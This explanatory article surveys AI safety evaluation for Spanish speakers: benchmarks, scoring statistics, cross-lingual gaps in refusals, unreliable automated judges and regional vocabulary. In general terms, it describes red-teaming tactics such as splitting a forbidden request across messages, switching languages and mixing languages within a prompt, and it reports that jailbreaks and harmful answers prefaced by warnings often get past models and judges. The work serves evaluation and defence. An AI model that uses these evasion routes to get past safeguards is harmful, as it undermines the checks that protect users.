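# Safety evaluation of AI in Latin America and Spanish-speaking countries

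## What safety evaluation is and what makes it local

Safety evaluation tests whether an AI model or system causes or assists harm, how often, and how badly. The harm may be a wrong dose in a medical answer, instructions for a weapon, or a slur against an ethnic group. Most AI systems in daily use in Spain and Latin America run on models that companies elsewhere built and tested mainly in English. The evidence that a system is safe for Spanish-speaking users is therefore usually a good result in another language, often from a test designed with another country in mind.

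The Instituto Cervantes, the Spanish public body that promotes the language, counts more than 640 million potential users of Spanish, according to *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (Monreal, 2026). Over 520 million are native speakers, 95 million have limited competence and more than 24 million are learners. According to the country tables in the Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025), Spain has about 47 million of the 459 million native speakers in Spanish-speaking countries, roughly one in ten. Mexico has 130 million and Colombia 52 million. The language of Brazil, the largest country in Latin America, is Portuguese, and evaluation results in Portuguese are not evidence about Spanish.

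It is less certain how many of these people use chatbots. For Colombia, the most reliable figures come from DANE's *Encuesta de Tecnologías de la Información y las Comunicaciones en Hogares* (2025), a household survey by the national statistics office. In 2024, 18.0% of internet users aged five and over used AI tools (20.4% in towns and 8.1% in rural areas). Since 79.3% of people used the internet, that comes to about one person in seven. Nine in ten of the AI users used the tools to communicate or ask questions. Colombia's ICT ministry, MinTIC, puts use at 30.6% among adolescents and 17.5% among adults.

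Those numbers are dated, and the Colombian 18% is best read as a minimum. A 2025 survey by CINTEL, a Colombian technology research centre, found that 48% of internet users use AI (The Standard CIO, 2025), but it sampled only a little over 400 people. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) cites a rise in weekly use from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025 across six countries, only one of them, Argentina, in Latin America.

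### Models and deployments

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A deployment is a model put to a particular use for particular people, such as a clinic's chatbot or a bank's complaints desk. To turn a model into a deployment, an organisation writes standing instructions for it, connects it to documents or booking systems, adds filters, chooses an interface and decides when staff take over.

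Each of these layers can add a fault or remove one. A model that gives sound advice on vaccines will give bad advice if the clinic has connected it to last year's vaccination schedule. A filter that sends every question about doses to a nurse may prevent harm from a model that sometimes suggests unsafe doses. So testing the model alone cannot establish whether a deployment is safe, and a test of one deployment is weak evidence about another.

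For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate test sets for large language models. The researchers concluded that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. Some harms also emerge only over several turns of conversation, so a test made of single questions cannot detect them.

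### Benchmarks, red-teaming and scoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that anyone can run the same items on several models and compare them. In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, for example, Mayor-Rocher, del Pozo Huerta and colleagues wrote thirty multiple-choice questions on grammar and vocabulary to test nine models' knowledge of Spanish. They told each model to answer as a native speaker from a given region, and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. A safety benchmark works similarly, but its items might be requests for a dangerous mixture of drugs. Its usual result is a harmful-response rate, the share of prompts to which the model gives an answer that scorers judge harmful.

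If 12 out of 400 answers are harmful, the rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If 300 prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be 1% (the rule of thumb for the upper limit is three divided by the number of prompts). At 20,000 conversations a month, that would mean 200 harmful answers. This estimate holds only if the prompts resemble what users write. An average also hides failures on topics that few prompts cover. If 10 prompts out of 1,000 concern a tropical disease and the model fails all ten, its harmful-response rate rises by only one percentage point.

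In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully so that developers can find and fix its faults. The practice began in military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, and then spread to computer security. A tester may pose as a nurse, spread a forbidden request over several messages or change language halfway through. Testers adapt to what they see, which helps them find faults that a fixed list of tests would miss but also makes two teams' results hard to compare.

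Many teams save their prompts as datasets for others to reuse, so the choice of prompts determines which harms anyone will notice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare several of these datasets. AdvBench, a set of 500 hostile text strings, counts anything that breaks a model's own safety constraints as harm, while HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. They note that most such datasets rely on English prompts and that institutions in the Global North created the overwhelming majority.

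Evaluators must then determine whether each answer is harmful. They can ask experts to score the answers, with doctors reading the medical ones and lawyers the legal ones, but this is slow and expensive, and competent people disagree. For large tests, evaluators therefore use an automated judge, an AI model that receives the prompt, the answer and a written scoring guide and returns a verdict. It can score thousands of answers in the time a doctor needs to score a few dozen.

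The judge also has weaknesses, which may be the same as those of the model under test. Friends in Bogotá call each other *marica*, a slur in Spain, so a judge that follows usage in Spain will wrongly record an insult. The usual check is to have people score a sample of the same answers and measure how often the judge's scores match theirs. This check is of little use for a Colombian deployment unless some of those people are Colombian.

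### Who can test, and what they can see

Access differs sharply from one kind of tester to another.

| Tester | Usually has access to | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's internals, its training data, unreleased versions, and the model with safeguards switched off | Knowledge of each customer's set-up and of conditions where the users live |
| Deploying organisation | Its own instructions, documents and filters, and real conversations with users | The training data, the internals, and any test results the developer keeps private |
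| Regulator | Whatever documents and access the law lets it demand | Anything outside its legal powers |
| Public institute | Models before release, where the developer agrees | Records of everyday use |
| Outside researcher | Public interfaces, and models that anyone may download | Unreleased versions, conversation records and private set-ups |

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, working as outside researchers, downloaded seven of their nine models and ran them on their own machines. They accessed the other two, both from OpenAI, through the company's paid interface. In Spain, AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, acts as the regulator. Latin America has no AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models, though Levy Daniel (2025) suggested supporting regional ones in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin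 America*.

When a Latin American organisation uses a foreign model, the people who know the model and the people who know its users work in different organisations, often on different continents. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, developers tend to care most about alignment (whether the model behaves as they intend) and reproducible results, while users may worry more about harms they know from experience but that formal tests seldom cover.

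### Three questions and a clinic in Colombia

A safety evaluation is locally grounded if it uses the users' variety of the language, covers harms that occur where they use the system, and judges the system's answers by the law that applies there.

In a hypothetical example, a network of public clinics in Colombia offers patients a health-advice chatbot on their phones. The foreign company that built the underlying model reports a low rate of harmful responses in its published tests, which are all in English. The clinics added instructions in Spanish and a link to their appointment system. The scenario is plausible, since 40.1% of Colombian internet users in DANE's survey had requested or cancelled medical appointments online, and 36.7% had looked up health information.

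A Colombian patient who asks whether she can take her iron tablets with a *tinto* means black coffee, and the right answer is to wait, because coffee hinders iron absorption. In Spain a *tinto* is a red wine, so a model that leans towards Peninsular usage may warn her about alcohol and never mention coffee. The English version of the question says "coffee" and is unambiguous. Names for foods also vary by region. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues divide Spanish into seven broad regional varieties, and the answers to their question about the common bean include *alubias*, *frijoles*, *caraotas* and *habas*, depending on the region. All nine models they tested identified the Peninsular variety best.

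The clinics' patients also include people who speak limited Spanish. The Instituto Cervantes puts about one million people in Colombia in its limited-competence group, which includes foreign residents and Indigenous people whose schooling in Spanish ended at primary level. Many other patients will be new to chatbots. Among Colombian internet users who had not used AI tools, 46.5% told DANE's interviewers that they did not know what AI was. Testers who recruit volunteers who already use chatbots will get questions that are tidier and more typical of city residents than those the clinics will get.

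There is some evidence that the language variety a person speaks can change how a model treats them, not just how well it understands them. Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, found that language models attached more negative stereotypes and lower-prestige jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. This result is a reason to run the same kind of test on Spanish, but it doesn't show that the same bias exists there.

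The harms a test needs to cover also depend on the place. Suppose a patient near Colombia's Caribbean coast has a fever and aching joints and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. Testers in London or Chicago would probably mark "yes, with food" as a safe answer. But mosquitoes spread dengue in the warmer parts of Colombia, and ibuprofen can worsen bleeding in a patient who has it, so the same answer is dangerous there unless the chatbot first asks about dengue. Translating the test would not fix this, because the testers did not think to check for dengue. A smaller example is the emergency number, which in Colombia is 123. Levy Daniel asks governments to start from harms the region already experiences, such as misleading answers in Spanish.

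Local law affects what counts as a good answer. A woman who is twenty weeks pregnant asks the chatbot where she can get an abortion. Colombia's Constitutional Court decriminalised abortion up to the twenty-fourth week in 2022, so a useful reply tells her where to go. Under a scoring guide based on the law of a US state with a ban, that reply would count as helping with a crime, and a refusal would count as safe. But refusing would harm this patient by delaying lawful care that has a deadline. Colombia's privacy law, Law 1581 of 2012, treats health data as sensitive, but the developer's English test is unlikely to check whether the chatbot gets proper consent before recording a diagnosis next to a patient's identity number.

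A test can be local in one of these three respects but not the others. Someone could translate an American benchmark into flawless Bogotá Spanish but still score it by American law, or write a test about dengue in English. The most common shortcut is to translate an existing benchmark into neutral Spanish, which makes only the language partly local and doesn't address the other two respects.

It seems sensible to use local tests to supplement shared ones, and to concentrate them on subjects where the right answer depends on place, such as health, law, public services and insults. When a country writes its own test, the results are harder to compare with those from other countries, and a small test set produces the wide margins of error described above. Some harms also hardly vary by place. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous everywhere, so only the language of the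 test matters. If safety behaviour carried over fully from English, much of the remaining work would be unnecessary, but researchers have measured gaps between languages.

### What it takes to run a test

Evaluation capacity is the people, test data, computing power, access to models, money and legal mandate that an evaluation requires. The hypothetical clinics already have part of it, because their nurses, unlike the developer, know what patients ask and how they phrase it.

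If three clinicians each spend three minutes on each of 500 answers, scoring takes 75 hours, and they have to repeat the work whenever the developer replaces the model. The clinics also need speakers from the coast and the highlands to write prompts, a lawyer for the scoring guide, and someone to run the tests and do the statistics. Real patients' messages would make the best test data, but they are health records, so the clinics must obtain consent or remove everything that identifies a patient. If the clinics publish the test set, developers may train on it, and a good score would then be weak evidence that a model is safe.

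Computing power becomes a serious cost if the clinics want to run a downloadable model themselves, but matters less if they reach the model over the internet and pay by use. A developer's automatic systems may suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful prompts, so testers need permission beforehand. They also need notice of any change to the model. The clinics can write both requirements into the purchase contract before signing it, but only a regulator with a legal mandate can compel the developer to run its own tests in Spanish or hand over the results.

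## Whether safety behaviour carries over from English to Spanish

Late in training, after a language model has learned to write, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. They give it examples of good replies, have people or other models rank its answers, and adjust it to favour the higher-ranked ones. Most of these examples and answers are in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and then only in a handful with plenty of data. A model that refuses a dangerous request in Spanish is therefore largely applying what it learned in English.

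### Why safety can weaken in another language

Language models tend to represent sentences with the same meaning in different languages as similar patterns of numbers. If the patterns for an English request and its Spanish translation are similar enough, training the model to refuse one also makes it refuse the other. The similarity depends largely on how much text the model has learned from in each language. Spanish is one of the most common languages online, so refusals should carry over from English to Spanish far better than to Yoruba or Javanese.

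Safety behaviour carries over imperfectly from English to Spanish. A model may recognise a drug by its English street name but not by the name people use in Medellín. The filters in a deployed product may also have been trained mostly on English. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that developers know which one to fix.

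Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated some of these causes with a statistical method from educational testing, where examiners use it to tell a weak pupil from a hard question. They estimated the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that one prompt in that one language. The multiplier α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

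Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and θ exceeds β by 2. The model answers safely 88% of the time in English. If γ and τ add up to 0.5 in another language, that rate falls to 82%, so harmful answers rise from 12% to 18%. The remedy depends on whether the whole language is harder (γ) or only a few prompts are (τ), but a developer can't tell which from the overall rate in each language.

The researchers tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular randomness setting, on 315 prompts in each of ten languages. They collected ten answers per prompt, for a total of 1.9 million responses. Spanish was not tested, and the closest language tested was Italian. Models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others too, which suggests a shared mechanism that a well-understood language could trigger as a whole. The gaps specific to one prompt and one language clustered in physical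 harms such as theft and weapons, and in languages with less data. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in those gaps, although a few severe mistranslations caused extreme values.

Models were not always less safe outside English. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict, but 22 of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, and failures to understand Bengali explained very little of the difference. On a second dataset, XSafety, which does include Spanish among its ten languages, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English, but this count does not show how often models gave harmful answers in Spanish.

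Averaged over all ten languages, the harmful-response rate ranged from 2.3% for the safest Claude configuration to 28.1% for the least safe Grok configuration. That difference is much larger than Grok's gap between English and Bengali. The Colombian clinics in the earlier example could therefore lose more safety by choosing a less safe model than by using a safe one in Spanish.

Developers can also train refusals directly in several languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained refusals back into versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that lacked them, then tested the refusals in twelve languages. The evaluation covered fluency and whether the model answered in the user's language, since a refusal in English is little help to someone who reads only Spanish.

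### Measurements in Spanish

Published harmful-response rates for current models in Spanish are scarce, even though the prompts needed to measure them exist. XSafety has a Spanish part, and so does M-ALERT, a 2024 benchmark with 75,000 prompts in five European languages. Evaluators could run either on a new model within days.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports a separate Spanish result for refusals. The experiment began with 300 harmful behaviours and retained 190 after checks. Each prompt had two parts, each in English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine language combinations. For one model, Mistral Small 4, the refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9) depending on which of the two parts was in Spanish, a net difference of 26 of the 190 behaviours. With a second automated judge, the difference was 12.1 points.

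This model's level of caution in Spanish therefore varied. The result matters for users who mix languages, such as an engineer in Monterrey who writes in Spanish but keeps the technical terms in English. A test made only of fully translated prompts would miss the effect. The result is exploratory and comes from one model, and a fall in refusals may not mean an equal rise in harmful answers, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to help.

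### Low harm through lack of understanding

A model can score well on a safety test because it does not understand the questions. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful prompts to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 228 of the prompts around Nigerian situations and adapted the others from existing datasets. Two native speakers per language scored the answers for harm and, separately, for signs that the model had understood the prompt. The published rates are based on about 120 answers for each model in each language.

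| Model | Measure | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Harmful answers | 13% | 1% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | Prompts understood | 99% | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | Harmful answers | 18% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompts understood | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Harmful answers | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Prompts understood | 98% | 92% | 98% |

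Qwen3 32B had its lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba because nearly all its answers there were useless. It understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused only 1%. Other models repeated the question or produced stock phrases about something else. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and refused more than half, which is much better evidence of safety.

The comprehension scores also have a weakness. GPT-4o mini surely understands more than half of English prompts, but it refused 47% of them, and the annotators may not have been able to judge comprehension from a curt refusal.

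The Pidgin results are the more useful warning for Spanish because they show that safety training may not carry over fully even to a language a model understands. Qwen3 32B understood most of the Pidgin prompts but gave harmful answers twice as often as in English. Large models read Spanish well, so a low harmful-response rate in Spanish is more likely than one in Yoruba to reflect safe behaviour rather than poor comprehension. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about the newest models.

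Later models, mainly small ones, show the same confusion. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models in seven languages, not including Spanish. When the models answered without using an outside tool, 2.0% of their responses were harmful (138 of 6,868). An audit of the answers in Lao and Haitian Creole found that the four closed models had refused every time. Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines, only 65.5% of the Lao answers and 54.1% of the Haitian Creole ones were refusals. Tests of small models in Spanish would be more useful if they recorded whether the model understood the prompt as well as whether its answer was harmful, especially for slang and regional terms.

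### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

An international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies has run three joint tests involving several languages since 2024. The network has no Latin American member.

| Test | Models | Subject | Languages | Spanish or Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ability: maths, reading, general knowledge | Fourteen, for general knowledge only | Both, for general knowledge only |
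| Ten-language test, first results February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safety of answers | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Neither |
| Agent test, full report 2026 | Two unnamed models | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Neither |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot as a rehearsal. The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same maths benchmark on the same model, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points because their software read the answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Correcting this raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%. Similar differences in test setup could produce an apparent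 gap between English and Spanish.

The US institute tested general knowledge with MMMLU, a benchmark that includes Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. The network reported only that the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. It published no score for Spanish or Portuguese.

The ten-language test did measure safety. The network outlined it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues gave the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The institutes took up to 699 prompts per language from three existing datasets and had native speakers translate them or check machine translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Human annotators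 decided whether each answer was acceptable.

They accepted an average of 85.1% of answers from one model and 73.7% from the other. Answers also had to be relevant, so not all of the rejected ones were harmful. Safety was usually a little weaker outside English, but the result for every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English one. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Privacy results were worse in English than in other languages, about 8 percentage points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

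French is the closest of these languages to Spanish, in grammar and in the amount of text available. It was also the only one besides English in which the models never switched languages partway through an answer. A modest gap between English and Spanish is therefore a reasonable guess, but it is uncertain because the institutes ran most tests once and had few annotators per language, and Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are now old models.

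The third test concerned agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as reading files or sending money. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reported average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but the difference appeared in only one of the two models. A fail did not always mean harm, because some tasks were harmless ones that the agent had to complete safely, and in English about 30% of these broke down for technical reasons.

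The network chose languages in which the participating institutes had native speakers. Kenya's participation therefore added Kiswahili and ten fraud tasks that the Kenyan team wrote. No participant added Spanish in this way, although the European Union took part in both later tests. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. Its next priority is agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and the institute announced no new round of language tests.

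### Where human reviewers and automated judges disagreed

In the ten-language test, the institutes compared the human verdicts with those of an automated judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. In its first summary, the network linked the problem especially to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures don't fit that explanation well, because the judge disagreed with humans more often in Japanese than in Kiswahili, which has far less data. An automated judge may therefore score Spanish answers incorrectly even though Spanish text is abundant.

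In most disagreements, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge rated the response safe because of the warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a given address. The model explained what such a test needs and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted this response, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

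Canada's reviewers, who scored the Cantonese answers, found that some of the judge's errors came from ignoring regional context. The reviewers had used Hong Kong Cantonese but applied Canadian law, under which some prompts no longer described anything wrong. A Spanish test will have the same problem if its prompts come from Mexico and its scoring guide comes from Spain.

Judging agents was harder. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the two judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. Both judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. In one task, the user told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent. In others, an agent began a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges passed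 it because the agent had not finished.

Newer judges do better on single answers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and it agreed with human evaluators on 93.2 to 96.6% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts in a sample of 300 responses. However, native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. For the other non-English languages, the evaluators relied on Google Translate, which can remove the slang or undertone that makes an answer harmful.

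A judge whose error rates differ between languages can hide a real gap in safety. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 14% in Spanish. If the judge detects 95% of the harmful answers in English but only 65% in Spanish, and never flags a harmless one, the measured rates will be 9.5% and 9.1%, so the model will appear slightly safer in Spanish. Adding more prompts won't correct this, because the judge will make the same mistakes on them.

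### How many prompts a comparison needs

Chance is a separate problem, and there more prompts do help. Suppose the scoring is perfect and an evaluator finds harmful-response rates of 10% in English and 14% in Spanish, with n prompts in each language. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance between repeated samples, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / n + 0.14 × 0.86 / n)

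With 200 prompts per language, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −2.4 to 10.4 points, so results in Spanish could be no worse than in English, or even a little better. With 1,000 prompts per language, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 6.8, which excludes zero, so the same 4-point gap is reliable evidence of a difference.

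| Prompts per language | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | Can the evaluator tell 10% from 14%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 points | −2.4 to 10.4 | No |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1.2 to 6.8 | Yes |

This calculation assumes the samples are independent, meaning that each language has different prompts and no prompt affects another's result. Asking the same 200 questions five times does not produce 1,000 independent prompts.

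Translating the same prompts also breaks the assumption, but this helps, because the evaluator can compare the two answers to each prompt. Suppose 18 of 200 prompts produce harmful answers in both languages, 2 only in English and 10 only in Spanish. The rates are again 10% and 14%, but the standard error of the gap is now about 1.7 points, because only the 12 prompts with different outcomes add to the uncertainty. The gap is therefore unlikely to be chance. However, both halves of the test contain only questions that make sense in English.

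The agent test had 156 tasks per language, which Seah and colleagues considered too few for firm statistical conclusions. They noted that a difference of 2 percentage points amounted to about three tasks. If the languages are treated as independent samples with pass rates near 40%, two of them would have to differ by roughly 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

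### What developers recommend and publish

The Frontier Model Forum's brief concerns the most severe misuse, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Public tests for these dangers are especially concentrated in English. The brief recommends that native speakers with expertise in the subject write the prompts and grade the answers, and that developers validate an automated judge separately in each language before relying on it. It also recommends that developers report results by language, type of harm and degree of disagreement between raters instead of giving a single overall score.

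The Forum's brief advises evaluators to go beyond counting refusals and find out whether a model gives an attacker more help than the attacker could get elsewhere. For Spanish, this requires knowing what a person can already find with a Spanish web search. No company can test 7,000 languages at this depth, so the Forum suggests tiers, with the fullest testing for languages chosen by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers and similar criteria. Spanish would be a strong candidate on number of speakers alone. But the brief contains no results for Spanish, and Spanish is also missing from the languages it lists for AILuminate, a well-known benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese to follow.

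Developers publish their own test results for a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers two forms of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Because the safeguards differ, a Spanish test result for one form would not establish how the other behaves.

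Anyone comparing cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should therefore check which form of the model each company tested in Spanish, how many prompts it used, and who verified the judge. They should also check which countries the prompts came from, because a row labelled "Spanish" could be based entirely on prompts from Spain. The Forum asks for results by dialect where relevant.

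## How well models handle the regional varieties of Spanish

A safety result based on prompts from Spain holds for Bogotá or Buenos Aires only if models handle the Spanish of those cities equally well. *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025) notes that readers in every Spanish-speaking country understand standard written Spanish. But people often write to a chatbot the way they talk.

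### Where the varieties differ

A car is a *coche* in Spain, a *carro* in much of Latin America and an *auto* in Argentina. VARILEX, a database that linguists compiled country by country, lists 9,057 words for 934 concepts, including 114 for one concept. Most of these differences are harmless, but some could change medical advice. In Latin America *pararse* usually means to stand up, while in Spain it means to stop. A Colombian patient who writes *me mareo cuando me paro* gets dizzy when standing up, which can be a side effect of blood-pressure tablets. A model that uses the meaning from Spain may interpret this as dizziness after stopping and ask about exercise instead.

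Grammar varies too, especially in how people address each other. Spaniards call a group of friends *vosotros*, while Latin Americans call them *ustedes*. Argentines, Uruguayans, many Central Americans and some Colombians call a single friend *vos* instead of *tú*. The verb changes as well, so "tell me how" becomes *decime cómo* instead of *dime cómo*. Testing a model only on harmful requests written with *dime* doesn't show whether it also refuses the *decime* versions.

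Slang is harder to cover because much of it is missing from dictionaries. *Lunfardo*, the slang of Buenos Aires, has about 6,000 words, of which the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary includes only about 300, according to *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2024). Irony and allusion may involve no unusual words. Annotators marked one comment in the paper's data, "A male kissing another male", as hate speech although it contains no slur. It was a reply to a news story about a Colombian trans model and her pregnant husband.

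Many speakers also mix languages within a sentence, such as Spanish and Guaraní in Paraguay or Spanish and English in the United States. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) lists language mixing and sarcasm among the things that make hate speech hard to detect.

### Tests of grammar and vocabulary

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues asked the models twenty questions about grammar and ten about vocabulary. One question was whether *vístete y corre* or *vístete y córrele* ("get dressed and run") sounds more natural, and the second is right only for Mexico and Central America. The nine models were all available by early 2025 and ranged from OpenAI's GPT-4o to downloadable models with 3 to 11 billion parameters.

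| Variety | GPT-4o, correct out of 30 | Average of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Peninsular | 29 | 22.7 |
| Rioplatense | 28 | 15.9 |
| Chilean | 24 | 16.6 |
| Continental Caribbean | 22 | 15.4 |
| Mexican and Central American | 21 | 14.8 |
| Andean | 21 | 13.7 |
| Antillean | 21 | 13.6 |

GPT-4o did almost as well on Rioplatense as on Peninsular Spanish, but Mistral 7B fell from 24 correct answers out of 30 to 10. Some questions have only two options, so the lower score may be no better than guessing. The low scores for Mexican and Central American Spanish surprised the researchers, because Mexican Spanish has more speakers than any other variety.

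The test has only thirty questions, and its answer key simplifies regional variation. The key follows northern usage for Spain and the speech of capital cities for Latin America, so the results are little guide to how a model would handle a speaker from Seville or from Colombia's Caribbean coast. The researchers suggest that Spain's advantage may come from training data. Average scores correlated strongly (0.94) with the number of words from each region in CEREAL, a large collection of Spanish web pages, but the correlation is based on only seven data points.

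*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) reports a much larger vocabulary test of ten models, with VARILEX as the answer key. In one format, the model plays someone from a given country and answers yes or no to a single word. In the other, it sees a list of words for one concept and picks every one it would normally use.

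The list format needs a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. Kawasaki counts the words that the model's list shares with the correct list and divides by the number of different words on the two lists together. The result is the Jaccard coefficient, J, which a second step corrects for luck:

J_adj = (J − E) / (1 − E)

E is the J expected from picking words at random. VARILEX has six words for a car, and three of them are common in Argentina: *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. If a model picks *auto* and *carro*, its picks and the Argentine list contain four different words between them and share one, so J is 0.25. E for two random picks is also about 0.25, so the adjusted score is 0. A model that picks *auto* and *coche* has a J of 0.67 and an adjusted score of 0.56.

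A perfect score is 1, and the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 0.35. Nine of the ten models scored highest on Spain, which averaged 0.38, followed by Argentina at 0.33. Every model scored lowest on Chile, at 0.13 to 0.15.

Chile has the fourth-largest share of text in CEREAL, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain its result. Kawasaki's analysis suggests that, in the list format, a country's score depends more on how much its vocabulary differs from Spain's than on the amount of text, although 21 countries are too few to be sure. Kawasaki acknowledges that problems with the answer key may also explain part of the result. GPT-4o answered 24 of Mayor-Rocher's 30 Chilean questions correctly, yet it scored 0.41 for Chile in Kawasaki's yes-or-no format, below the 0.50 expected from random answers.

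The question format greatly changed the results. Equatorial Guinea came last on average in the yes-or-no format and third in the list format. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to nearly every yes-or-no question, accepting only 1.5% of the correct words and scoring zero for 15 countries. In the list format, it outscored four models that had done much better than it in the yes-or-no format. An evaluator who used only yes-or-no questions would have concluded that it could recognize almost no Latin American vocabulary.

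### Knowledge of Latin American culture

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer questions about the countries themselves. Its benchmark, LatamQA, has more than 26,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on a Wikipedia article.

The researchers started from Wikipedia category pages such as "Cultura de Chile" and followed links through up to five levels of subcategories. A sociologist removed irrelevant branches, which left 154,000 articles. The team then used Wikipedia's structured data to discard articles that were not about the country, and trained a classifier on 500 hand-labelled articles to pick out the culturally relevant ones. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions, each with a correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. Another model, Qwen3-Max, sorted Wikidata's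 entity types into categories such as food, religion and dialect so that the researchers could compare results by subject. Two experts rated a sample of 100 questions and rejected two.

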